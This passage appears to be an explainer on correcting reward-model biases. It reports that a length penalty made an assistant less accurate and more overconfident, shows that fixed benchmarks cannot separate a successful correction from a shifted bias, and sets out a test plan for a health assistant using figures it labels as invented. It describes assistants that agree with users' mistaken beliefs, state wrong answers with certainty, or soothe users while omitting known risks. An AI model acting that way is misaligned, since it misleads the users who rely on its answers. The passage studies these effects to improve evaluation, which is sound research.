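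The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But at λ = 8 the assistant got more open questions wrong, stated more confidence in its answers, and its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points.

Runs without the penalty kept accuracy and confidence at about their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers think the penalty pushed the assistant towards confident wording by discouraging hedging, which reward models already score poorly. They did not test this explanation directly or check whether the assistant refused more questions. The experiment also used only one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for open-question accuracy at λ =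 8 is 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

Sycophancy did not clearly change, but the starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left little room for an increase. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses about personal conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement in conversations like these.

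In a review of 30 published corrections, five lowered quality in at least one setting. One of these was the direction-removal method, which some of the researchers who conducted the review had developed. Another twelve improved an assistant's responses, but the studies did not track enough other biases to show that none had grown. Studies of the remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on response quality.

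### Why a fixed set of responses can't settle the question

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses. They can show that, on those responses, a corrected reward model no longer gives extra points for length. But during training, the reward model scores the assistant's own responses, where length may go together with other qualities.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows exactly how good every response is. In a simplified example adapted from their proof, the original reward adds up a response's length, confidence and accuracy, and the correction removes length. These features are unrelated in the test responses, so the correction appears to remove only length.

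The result of training depends on how the features are related in the starting assistant's responses. The table compares training on the corrected reward with training on the original one, at β = 1. Changes are in standard deviations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
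| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more overconfident wording |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and test responses, so the benchmark scores are also the same. Length falls by one standard deviation in each row. In the third row, the assistant's longer answers tend to be more accurate and more cautious, so removing the reward for length makes its answers less accurate and more confident.

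If the assistant wrote the test responses before training, a developer can estimate the effect of training by giving high-scoring responses more weight. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the assistant rarely wrote before.

The problem also appears with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues applied locally weighted regression to five of them and had each choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-N compares. With one of the reward models, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

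Arena users vote on an assistant's own responses, but even with style control the votes give an overall ranking, which doesn't show which other habits changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. The developer then compares the responses with those obtained using the uncorrected reward model, checking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

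They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because shrinking every score has the same effect as raising β. In the earlier example with β at 1/3, halving every score would leave the rankings unchanged but lower the share of gentle answers from 93% to 78%, which a developer could mistake for a successful correction of tone. GRPO's usual rescaling would largely cancel the effect of halving the scores.

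### A test plan for the health assistant

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to soothing answers that leave out a known risk, such as Response B, and the developer adds a penalty for reassurance. To test the correction, the developer trains one assistant with the original reward model and another with the corrected one.

The starting model, training prompts, β, number of training steps, system prompt and sampling settings should all stay the same. The developer then repeats the comparison with a starting model from another family. Each version needs several training runs. In the length penalty experiment, testing on 1,000 questions would by itself give a margin of error of about 3 points, but the actual margin was about 11 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from differences between runs, which more questions would not have removed.

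The test questions should be new to the assistant and include cases where different tones are right:

- questions with a known risk, such as the one-in-five chance of inheriting the disease
- emergencies, such as an inhaler that has stopped helping
- harmless worries, where reassurance is the correct answer
- mistaken beliefs, such as "my risk is only about one in twenty"
- questions without a precise answer, such as how long a particular patient will live.

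Clinicians write down what a correct answer must say before they see any responses. The assistant answers in its own words, because a multiple-choice test could miss the kind of damage that the length penalty caused. Graders don't know which version of the assistant produced each answer.

The figures below are invented, but they show how to read the results.

| Measure | Original reward model | Success | Shifted bias | Overcorrection |
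|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures without giving a known risk (the target) | 40% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Correct overall, including the figure and the urgency | 70% | 78% | 62% | 61% |
| Wrong answers stated without a hedge | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Agrees with a mistaken belief | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Readers find the tone too cold | 10% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Average length (words) | 140 | 142 | 138 | 139 |

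The target improves in all three cases, so a developer who measured only the target would approve all three corrections. In the shifted case, the assistant has stopped soothing people but now states wrong answers with more certainty. In the overcorrected case, no other habit on the list has increased, but the assistant no longer reassures people whose symptoms are harmless, so more of its answers are wrong.

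If accuracy rises but another bias grows, the developer has to weigh the gain against that bias before deciding whether to release the model. If accuracy and the other habits stay the same, the correction has changed only the tone, which may be all the developer wanted.

The developer should decide before the test how large a change matters, and count a change only if its 95% interval excludes zero. If the four measures of other habits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among them is about 19%. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer shifted biases. The developer can repeat the test to check a surprising result. A successful result applies only to the habits on the list, so the test would miss heavier use of bold text, for example.

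If the bias has shifted, the developer can correct for confidence as well and rerun the whole test. If the penalty has overcorrected, the next step is to try it at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If any of these gives more accurate answers than the original reward model, the full penalty was too strong. If none does, the penalty is probably removing reassurance that people needed, and it should apply only when an answer leaves out a real risk.
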